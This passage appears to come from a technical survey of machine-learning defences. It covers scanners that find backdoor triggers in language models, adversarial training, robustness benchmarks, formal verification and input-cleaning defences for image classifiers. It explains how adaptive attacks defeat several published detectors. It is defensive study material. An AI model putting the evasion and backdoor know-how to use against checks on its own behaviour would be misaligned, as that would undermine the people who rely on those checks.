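Recent scanners avoid guessing the trigger from scratch. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) looks for the attacker's intended response instead. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also tends to complete that sentence with unusually high probability when given its first word, even without the trigger. The scanner tries possible first words and looks for such completions. It outperformed five earlier methods in tests on 153 models. It can also work through a query interface that returns the probability of each word.

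*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests the fragments for signs of a trigger in the model's output probabilities and its attention, the internal values that determine how much each word affects the others. It recovered working triggers in several types of model without retraining. It requires the model's weights, so customers can use it on models they can download but not on those available only through an interface.

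Both scanners work best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. If a backdoor instead makes the model write subtly insecure code, there is no single sentence for the scanners to find.

### Costs and access

Xu and colleagues argue for checking whether a network has a backdoor before trying to remove one, since most suppliers' networks are probably clean and unnecessary repairs take time and reduce accuracy. This is sensible for a firm that has the weights, as long as it does not treat a negative result as proof that the network is safe. If the firm suspects the supplier itself and a hidden backdoor could endanger people, it has good reason to choose another supplier.

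| | Trigger search and unlearning | Fine-pruning | STRIP | Meta-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in ETSI's table | Under backdoors; the search leaves the model unchanged, unlearning changes it | Under backdoors, as a change to the model | Under backdoors, as a defence that leaves the model unchanged | Under backdoors, as a defence that leaves the model unchanged |
| Cost in accuracy | None for the search; up to 3.6 points for unlearning | At most 0.2 points in the original tests; a rapid loss in a later one | None in the network, but about 1% of clean inputs set off a false alarm | None, though the firm may reject a sound network |
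| Overhead | From under a minute to 17 days for a full search, depending on the network, then one pass of retraining | Minutes of retraining | At least ten extra runs of the network per input | About 14 hours of preparation per task, then milliseconds per network |
| Attackers who know of the defence | Can use large or selective triggers, or backdoor many labels | Pruning-aware attacks mostly failed; no guarantee against others | Can use class-specific triggers or match the entropy of clean inputs | Always evade the basic version; average AUC of 89% for the randomised one |
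| Access the defender needs | Weights and clean labelled images | Weights and clean labelled images | Queries that return probabilities, and clean images | Queries that return probabilities, a small clean dataset and the ability to train thousands of networks |

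## Case: training a classifier on adversarial examples

A classifier with clean training data and no backdoor is still vulnerable to evasion, because an attacker can use its gradients to find small changes to an input that lead to a wrong answer. In adversarial training, the developer uses the same method to generate altered inputs throughout training and trains the network to classify them correctly.

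### How small changes add up

Take a classifier that multiplies three features by the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. For the input (0.2, 0.1, 0.3), the score is

0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.13

so the answer is "cat". Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.15. The attacker lowers the two features with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, which gives (0.05, 0.25, 0.15). Every change pushes the score down, by a total of 0.15 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.15. The score falls to −0.02, and the answer becomes "dog".

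These changes are large compared with the features themselves, but with more features, each change can be much smaller. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who changes each number by 8/255 of its full range, or about 0.03, can move the score by 0.96. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.02, because most increases and decreases cancel out. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

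A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given input it often behaves almost as if it were. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input then does the job of the weights. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker moves every number by the full allowance, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested a single-step attack on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), it reduced the accuracy to 6.4%.

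### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that move no pixel by more than 8/255. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer looks for parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for an example, no change in S could make the network misclassify it.

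Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small FGSM steps instead of one big one. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the limit of 8/255.
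3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, and move every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than 8/255 from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Do steps 3 and 4 seven times in all.
6. Update the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels.
7. Start again with the next batch.

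The developer has to make new adversarial examples for every batch because the network changes during training, and it may now correctly classify examples that it misclassified earlier.

Danskin's theorem supports step 6. For smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the loss fell steadily in the experiments. To check whether PGD was missing much worse inputs, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients.

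Training with FGSM alone takes less computation but is less reliable. At the larger limits, the networks learned to recognise only the narrow range of examples FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Researchers are still trying to make single-step training safe. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs without a safeguard. With it, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network reached 50.45% accuracy under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10. A multi-step method still did better but took several times as much computation.

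The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image.

### From 46% to 75% on CIFAR-10

The 2017 network classified 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design trained normally. Its accuracy was 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% against a 20-step version. Accuracy was higher, at 64.2%, when attackers could not see the parameters and instead used PGD on a separately trained copy to make adversarial examples.

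Researchers now compare such results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. The table gives the leading models as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
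| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Even the leading model on CIFAR-10 misclassifies a quarter of the images under attack, whereas ordinary classifiers make almost no mistakes on the dataset without an attack. The figures have also stood for some time, as the newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. They supplemented CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with 300 million made by image generators, and trained the network on 500 million samples in total, counting repeats. This took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

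In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues added the last 1.57 points without retraining. They froze the weights and inserted a filter before each activation function, the nonlinear step in a layer. If a value is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average. This removes small variations that attackers can exploit but the network hardly needs, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 points. Collecting the averages took less than two minutes for two similar networks. ETSI would count this as changing the model, since the filter alters the network's internal calculations. The filter does not replace adversarial training, because it gave no comparable benefit to normally trained networks.

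### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted formulas to the results. For perfectly realistic training images, one of the formulas is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but E remains however much the developer spends. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%.

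Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. This is about a billion times the computing used for their best network, which one such processor could in principle have trained in about a month. In the short run, using the same amount of computing more efficiently helps more. According to their formulas, earlier developers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same amount of computing, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, by about one point.

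They also checked whether the attacked images still matched their labels. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 test images that the team's best network misclassified under attack, and judged 727 invalid. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In others, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, so the "wrong" answer was reasonable. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

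People would score about 96% on the same images, assuming they correctly classify every image that the network does. The comparison favours people, because the attack was designed to fool the network, and three colleagues are a small sample. Still, the result suggests that bad test images explain only a small part of the network's errors.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) compared 36 vision models trained in various ways and found that robustness improved slowly with more data and larger models. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2% lower attack success rate on average, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4% lower rate. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far more images.

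### The accuracy lost on ordinary images

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 models on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier is 99.5% accurate and the top robust model is 93.6% accurate, so the robust model misclassifies about 13 times as many clean images.

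Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust models scored lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these matches are approximate. Many of the robust CIFAR models also had extra training data, which their ordinary counterparts may not have had, so the true difference could be larger.

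Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that it is inherent and not just a result of poor training. A simple case shows their reasoning. Suppose one feature of an input indicates the right label 95% of the time, and small changes cannot flip it. Hundreds of other features are each only slightly better than guessing, but together they are almost always right. An ordinary classifier uses all the features and is nearly perfect, but an attacker can shift each weak feature slightly so that together they indicate the wrong label. A classifier that withstands this attack must ignore the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95%. More data would not help, because the attacker controls the features needed to exceed that limit.

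The argument proves that the conflict exists for some kinds of data, but it doesn't establish how much of the loss on real photographs the conflict causes. In 2022, Pang and colleagues replied that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. The usual definition requires a network to give the same label to every version of an image within the limit, even when a change has altered what the image shows. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found are examples of this problem, although they account for only about a quarter of their network's errors under attack.

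Other researchers have reduced the loss of clean accuracy through better training. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of new robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.54% to 91%. Some of that progress came from better network designs. On CIFAR-10, a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one comes closest to the best ordinary model, with a gap of 4.27 points. The evidence so far fits a trade-off that is partly inherent but smaller than early results suggested. A developer choosing a model today faces that trade-off whether or not it is inherent.

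### Changes outside the training limit

Adversarial training prepares a network for the changes in S but guarantees nothing about other changes. A limit of 8/255 per pixel allows an attacker to alter the whole image slightly, but excludes a black sticker that covers 1% of it. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. An attacker could put a sticker on a road much more easily than make a precise change to every pixel in a car's camera.

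*Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests of ten RobustBench models under several kinds of limit on how an attack can change the input, including limits on the total size of the change. The worst-case gap between limits averaged 23.5 points, so a model's leaderboard score can be a poor guide to how it handles a different attack. In Zimmerli's experiments, adversarial fine-tuning helped networks handle structural changes to images but not changes in colour.

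A developer can add more kinds of change to S, but this makes the inner problem harder and gives the network more to learn. Choosing S also requires judging which images should count as the same. ETSI notes that the usual mathematical measures of distance do not match human perception well. A slight rotation of a photograph changes many pixels by a large amount, yet a person would barely notice it.

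### Measuring robustness with attacks

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class, and one only queries the model. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. Using the same attacks for every model makes scores comparable and prevents researchers from choosing a weak attack to make their defence look strong.

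The main danger is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. For instance, if a step in the network rounds its values, the gradient may be zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. ETSI describes how attackers get round this by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when they calculate gradients. Query-only attacks are another check because they don't use gradients.

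The current CIFAR-10 leader needs this scrutiny because its filter masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They found that the filter also improved resistance to query-based attacks, and that an adaptive attack reduced the gain only slightly. These checks make the 75.28% more credible, but it remains an upper limit because a stronger attack could lower it. RobustBench invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

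### Proving that no attack works

Formal verification tries to prove that no change within the limit alters the classifier's answer. Given enough time, a complete verifier always produces either a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may fail to decide. The share of test images that are correctly classified and have a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound.

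For the three-feature classifier, a proof takes one line. If each feature can change by at most 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.03, so the answer is always "cat". Deep networks are harder because of their nonlinear steps. In many networks each neuron is a ReLU, which passes on positive values and outputs zero for negative ones. If a neuron's input could be anywhere from −1 to 2, the verifier does not know which rule applies. It then proceeds by "branch and bound":

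1. Calculate the range of values each neuron can take, using straight lines to enclose the possible outputs of undecided neurons.
2. Check whether the correct label's score stays above all the others throughout these ranges. If it does, the proof is complete.
3. If not, pick an undecided neuron and split the problem in two, one case where its input is positive and one where it is negative.
4. Repeat for each case until all have proofs or one yields a genuine counterexample.

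Every split can double the work, so 30 undecided neurons could mean more than a billion cases. *E-Globe* (2026) explains that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Good verifiers split less by calculating tighter ranges, which settle many cases early. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), tools based on this approach have won every recent edition of the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP.

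α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmarks ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A network's inclusion does not mean that the tools can verify it for every input, and a tool that runs out of time scores nothing. Verification is also harder when the perturbation limit is larger, because more neurons could be either active or inactive. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe one tool that handles larger networks by offering only probabilistic guarantees. Randomised smoothing also gives up certainty to handle larger networks.

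The competition allows at most six hours per benchmark, which could cover 100 images at 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could take 25 days on one machine.

Even a complete proof usually describes a network that calculates with exact numbers, while real computers round. Ladner and colleagues tightened the 2026 rules because rounding could make a counterexample valid for one program and invalid for another. Some verifiers analyse the actual software, including its rounding, but these solved only a single-digit percentage of the whole-network problems in the tests reported in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

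Developers can make verification easier by training a network to have fewer undecided neurons, or by limiting how quickly its output can change as the input changes. ETSI warns that strictly enforcing such a limit reduces accuracy on complex tasks.

### Testing as part of training

ETSI lists robustness evaluation beside hardening because developers alternate between the two, a reason that applies especially well to adversarial training. The PGD attack in steps 2 to 5 already tests the current network, and step 6 uses the results. Training by the fast method with a safeguard also included a ten-step attack after every pass through the training data, and the scores were used to choose which version of the network to keep.

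This close connection is risky because a network can become good at resisting the particular attack used to train or select it. The effect was mild in the 2017 network, whose accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8% under a longer attack, and severe in the collapse of FGSM training. A developer should therefore keep a different, stronger attack for the final test. An operator who cannot retrain a model can still use these tests to decide whether to buy it, or how much protection to build around it.

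### Costs and access

Adversarial training suits developers who control training and expect attackers to make small changes to inputs. With a ten-step attack, each training iteration requires about nine times as much computation as usual. Developers with less computing power can download one of RobustBench's more than 80 robust models as a starting point, if one suits their task.

| | Adversarial training | Testing with attacks | Formal verification |
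|---|---|---|---|
| Place in ETSI's table | Under evasion, as a change to the model | Under evasion, listed with changes to the model, though it makes none | Under evasion, listed with changes to the model, though it makes none |
| Cost in accuracy | On average 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, against the same or similar designs | None | None, unless the developer trains the network to be easier to verify |
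| Overhead | About nine times the computing per training iteration with a ten-step attack; none per query | Many runs of the network for each test image | Minutes or more per image; can double with every undecided neuron |
| Attackers who know of the defence | Best CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28% accuracy within the limit; protection is weaker outside it | Can find errors that the standard attacks missed | Cannot succeed within the proven limit, apart from rounding errors; free to go beyond it |
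| Access the defender needs | Weights, training data and the ability to train | Weights for the full set of attacks; queries for some | Weights and the network's design |

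## Case: screening, cleaning and smoothing inputs around a fixed classifier

Suppose a company runs an image classifier that it cannot retrain, perhaps because the supplier kept the training data. The company cannot use adversarial training, but it still controls which images reach the classifier and what happens to the answers. It can screen out suspicious images, clean every image before classification, or classify many noisy copies of each image and take a vote. Researchers have repeatedly published good results for screening and cleaning defences that others later broke. Voting comes with a proof of robustness, but it takes far more computing per image.

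### Comparing answers before and after simplifying an image

A computer usually stores each colour of each pixel at one of 256 levels, many more than a person needs to recognise a cat. The extra detail gives an attacker room for changes that nobody notices. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed removing some of the detail and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. They simplified, or "squeezed", images in three ways:

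- *Reducing the colour depth* rounds each value to fewer levels. With only two levels, every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes black or white. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 then has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8.
- *Median smoothing* replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few isolated pixels.
- *Non-local smoothing* averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

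The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed version. If the classifier gives the M labels probabilities p₁ to p_M for the original and q₁ to q_M for a squeezed version, the score is

score = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |p_M − q_M|

The score is 0 if the two answers are identical and 2 if the classifier is completely certain of a different label each time. Suppose the classifier gives the original 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and gives the squeezed version 0.2 and 0.8. The score is then 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector takes the highest score among the squeezed versions and rejects the image if that score is above a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only legitimate images, aiming to reject no more than 5% of them. For CIFAR-10 photographs the threshold was 1.14, so the detector would reject this image.

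Xu and colleagues tested the detector on eleven attacks by attackers who did not know about it. On average, it caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, with false alarm rates of 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. It did poorly on some attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught only 20.8% of the examples made with FGSM, one of the oldest and simplest attacks. They suspect that FGSM is harder to detect because it makes larger changes than newer attacks, and squeezing works best on small ones.

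He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an early version of the detector with full knowledge of how it worked. They adjusted each image until the classifier gave the same wrong answer with and without smoothing. Rounding the colours leaves no useful gradient, so they ignored that step when calculating gradients and checked whether each intermediate image got past the whole detector. If none did, they started again from a different random point. They tested 100 images each from a dataset of handwritten digits and from CIFAR-10, and found an undetected adversarial example for every image that the classifier had originally got right. On CIFAR-10, where the detector treats higher scores as more suspicious, these examples had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the untouched photographs.

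Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on digits with their own classifier and a much lower threshold, and it succeeded on 68% of images. When they varied the cutoff between black and white at random, the success rate fell to 17%, but an attack prepared for three cutoffs at once succeeded 46.5% of the time. Many of the attacked digits also looked odd. Limiting the change in each pixel to 0.3 reduced the success rate to 1%. The 1% figure is weak evidence for the detector, because the researchers appear to have trimmed the changes in images the attack had already produced, whereas an attacker who knew the limit would search within it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks, run at stronger settings, could get past the detector with little visible distortion.

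### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Detectors other than feature squeezing had similar weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of them. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against attackers unaware of them. Against attackers with full knowledge of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

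For detectors that are separate networks, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and the detector as a single network with one extra label, "adversarial". Let Z₁ to Z_N be the classifier's scores for the ordinary labels, and let D be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags an image. The extra label gets the score

Z_(N+1) = (D + 1) · max(Z₁, …, Z_N)

If the highest ordinary score is 10 and D is 0.2, the extra label scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.2, it scores 8 and loses. The attacker then runs a standard attack on the combined network, aiming for a wrong but ordinary label. Any image that gets such a label has fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

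One of the ten detectors was a network that Gong and colleagues had trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. It caught 98% of adversarial digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attack on the classifier and detector together succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. Gong and colleagues had made no claims for the detector on CIFAR-10, where it was of little use even against attackers unaware of it, because catching 70% of adversarial examples meant rejecting 40% of ordinary photographs.

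Combining several weak detectors does not necessarily produce a strong one. He et al. combined three of the ten and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The average change an attacker needed on CIFAR-10, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see. One reason is that the detectors share weaknesses. Images designed to get past Gong's detector also got past one of the others 96% of the time.

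### Why detection is about as hard as robust classification

A detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, not work out what it originally showed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, if computing time is unlimited, this advantage lets a detector withstand attacker's changes at most twice as large as those a classifier could withstand.

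Suppose a system with a detector is robust on some image up to a distance ε. It labels the clean image correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Anyone could then, in principle, build a classifier that never rejects anything and is right about every altered version within ε/2:

1. Give the altered image to the system. If the system accepts it, use that label.
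2. If the system rejects it, search all the images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because the clean original is within ε/2 of the input and the system accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the system never accepts an image with a wrong label, so the label is correct. Similarly, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

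Nobody could carry out the search in step 2 for a real network, but the theorem can be used to check published claims. If a detector really gives 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of 8/255 per pixel, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist. The best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and later tests broke many of the detectors completely.

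The theorem does not prove those 12 results wrong, because an extremely slow classifier might be much more robust than a practical one. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness that way, and that a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. The construction needs no more data than the detector did. Today's leading CIFAR-10 classifier keeps 75.28% accuracy at 8/255, so a claim that a detector does much better than that at 16/255 still needs unusually strong evidence.

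### Rebuilding the image

A company that doesn't want to turn customers' images away can try to repair them. *MagNet*, by Meng and Chen (2017), uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input from a simpler internal description. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images reproduces those well and unusual ones badly. MagNet rejects an image if it differs too much from its rebuilt version, or if the classifier's probabilities for the two do. Otherwise, it passes the rebuilt version to the classifier. An attacker's large changes tend to trigger a rejection, and rebuilding removes many of the small ones.

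Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. The strongest attack they tried reduced an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0%. MagNet rejected or correctly classified between 77.5% and 93.7% of the adversarial images, depending on the version of the attack. On handwritten digits, it did the same for at least 92% of the images from every attack. Accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 99.4% to 99.1% on digits.

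The MagNet paper acknowledges that attackers who knew the defence's parameters could defeat it every time. To counter them, MagNet trains eight autoencoders and picks one at random, so it relies on the attacker not knowing which one is in use, much as a cipher relies on a secret key. This raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 80%.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, got past MagNet without the key. They trained 32 autoencoders, looked for images that fooled all of them, and tried those images on a MagNet whose parameters they had not used. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on digits and 100% on CIFAR-10, where the average change to an image rose only from 0.30 to 0.45. The comparison with ciphers fails because autoencoders trained on similar images end up with similar weaknesses, whereas a message made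 for one key is useless with another.

Cleaning can also make an attacked image worse by moving it further from the original. When Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN, another cleaner, the average distance was 4.3 before cleaning and 5.8 afterwards.

### Cleaning with diffusion models

More recent cleaners use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, which learn to turn noise into a realistic picture in small steps. The best-known method, DiffPure, works like this:

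1. Add random noise to the incoming image, enough to drown out the attacker's changes.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise.
3. Give the result to the unchanged classifier.

The amount of noise is hard to choose. As *NADD* (2026) explains, more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the picture, and the model may then produce a convincing image of the wrong thing.

The randomness and the long chain of steps also make these cleaners hard to test. To get an exact gradient, an attacker has to trace the calculation back through every step, which takes a lot of memory, and the next run will use different noise. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published ways around such obstacles in a paper on "obfuscated gradients". One method uses a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, as attackers do against rounding, and Vassilev and colleagues report that it broke several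 defences. For random defences, ETSI describes a companion technique that estimates the gradient over the possible random choices.

Attackers usually approximate a cleaner by assuming that it returns its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely alter a clean image. Diffusion models alter even clean images considerably, so the approximation is poor and the attack is weak. A diffusion cleaner can therefore do well in such a test without being robust. The paper also finds that cleaners rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth the attacker's changes or redirect their effect.

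Better attacks have since lowered estimates of how robust diffusion cleaners are. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) and *FlowPure* (2025) both report that earlier work overestimated this robustness. According to *FlowPure*, the strongest attack at that time was DiffHammer, which looks for the random paths through the cleaning process that are easiest to exploit. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to calculate exact gradients with less memory, and describes cleaners as particularly vulnerable to attackers who have these gradients.

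In *Keep It Real* (2025), a first attack, which used a simpler network as a stand-in for the cleaner, failed. A second used 100 steps of PGD against a weak cleaner with only nine denoising steps, and reduced estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. This took two A100 graphics processors two days, at 16 images per processor per day, so the estimate rests on roughly 64 images. A stronger cleaner might do better. But the hour and a half of computing per image mainly hinders researchers who need to test thousands of images, since a criminal may need only one.

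### Attackers who make little effort

ETSI argues that some breakable defences are worth keeping because adaptive attacks take extra work, but the extra computation is often modest. Xu et al. timed the adaptive attack on feature squeezing at about 20 seconds per digit, some 60 times longer than the ordinary version. Designing the attack takes more skill than running it, but only one person has to design it. He et al. shared their code with Xu et al., and many researchers publish theirs.

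The better argument for ETSI's position is that many real attackers don't use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). The detector sent images it classified with low confidence to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these images, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring. Identity checks have attracted similarly crude attacks. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, using methods such as masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

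These cases support ETSI's claim that attackers make little effort, but they do not show that the defences in its table would stop these attacks. Feature squeezing flags an input if removing fine detail changes the classifier's answer. An attacker who blurs a company's logo has already removed fine detail, so the classifier may well give the same wrong answer before and after squeezing. An operator who expects this kind of attack should test defences on cropped and blurred images rather than rely on good results against FGSM or PGD.

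The phishing sample is also limited to images that the detector was unsure about. An attacker who uses optimisation can aim for a confident wrong answer, and such an image would never have reached the analysts, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common these attacks are. The case does support sending uncertain images to people, which leaves the model unchanged and does not depend on how the attacker made the image.

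### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing does not require anyone to tell altered images from ordinary ones. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies them all, and returns the label with the most votes. A small change by an attacker makes little difference among so much noise, and the operator can calculate how large a change the vote will withstand:

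R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. No change to the input smaller than R can alter the winning label, whatever the attacker knows.

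The formula comes from treating the image as a point and its noisy copies as a cloud around it. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between the winning label and all the others, because no other shape of boundary lets the attacker win with a smaller change for the same share of votes. If the boundary is at a distance R from the image, the share of the cloud on the winning side is Φ(R/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for R gives the formula. The attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary, and when the image reaches it, the winning label has exactly half the votes.

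A distance of 0.64 is fairly small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph, it allows a change of about 3/255 in each. The usual limit in tests is 8/255 per number, which corresponds to a distance of 1.74 if every number changes by that much. To certify that distance with noise of 0.5, the winning label would need 99.97% of the votes. A sticker that covers ten pixels and changes each of their values by 0.5 is at a distance of 2.7. Raising the noise level σ increases the radius for a given share of the votes, but it also hides more of the picture, which can lower that share. If doubling the noise to 1.0 cuts the winning share from 90% to 70%, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.52.

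The operator also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies and allow for sampling error. The table shows the best case, in which every copy gets the same label.

| Noisy copies | Share of votes the operator can be 99.9% sure of | Radius with noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | Almost 0 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |

If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the operator can be 99.9% sure only that the true share is at least about 87%, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.56. A useful certificate therefore takes hundreds or thousands of classifier runs per image.

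Vassilev and colleagues credit smoothing to Lecuyer and colleagues and its improvement to Cohen and colleagues. They say it gives provable protection even for classifiers trained on ImageNet. It typically certifies only some of the test images, and it reduces accuracy. As with voting defences against poisoned data, a certified answer can still be wrong.

### Putting a denoiser in front

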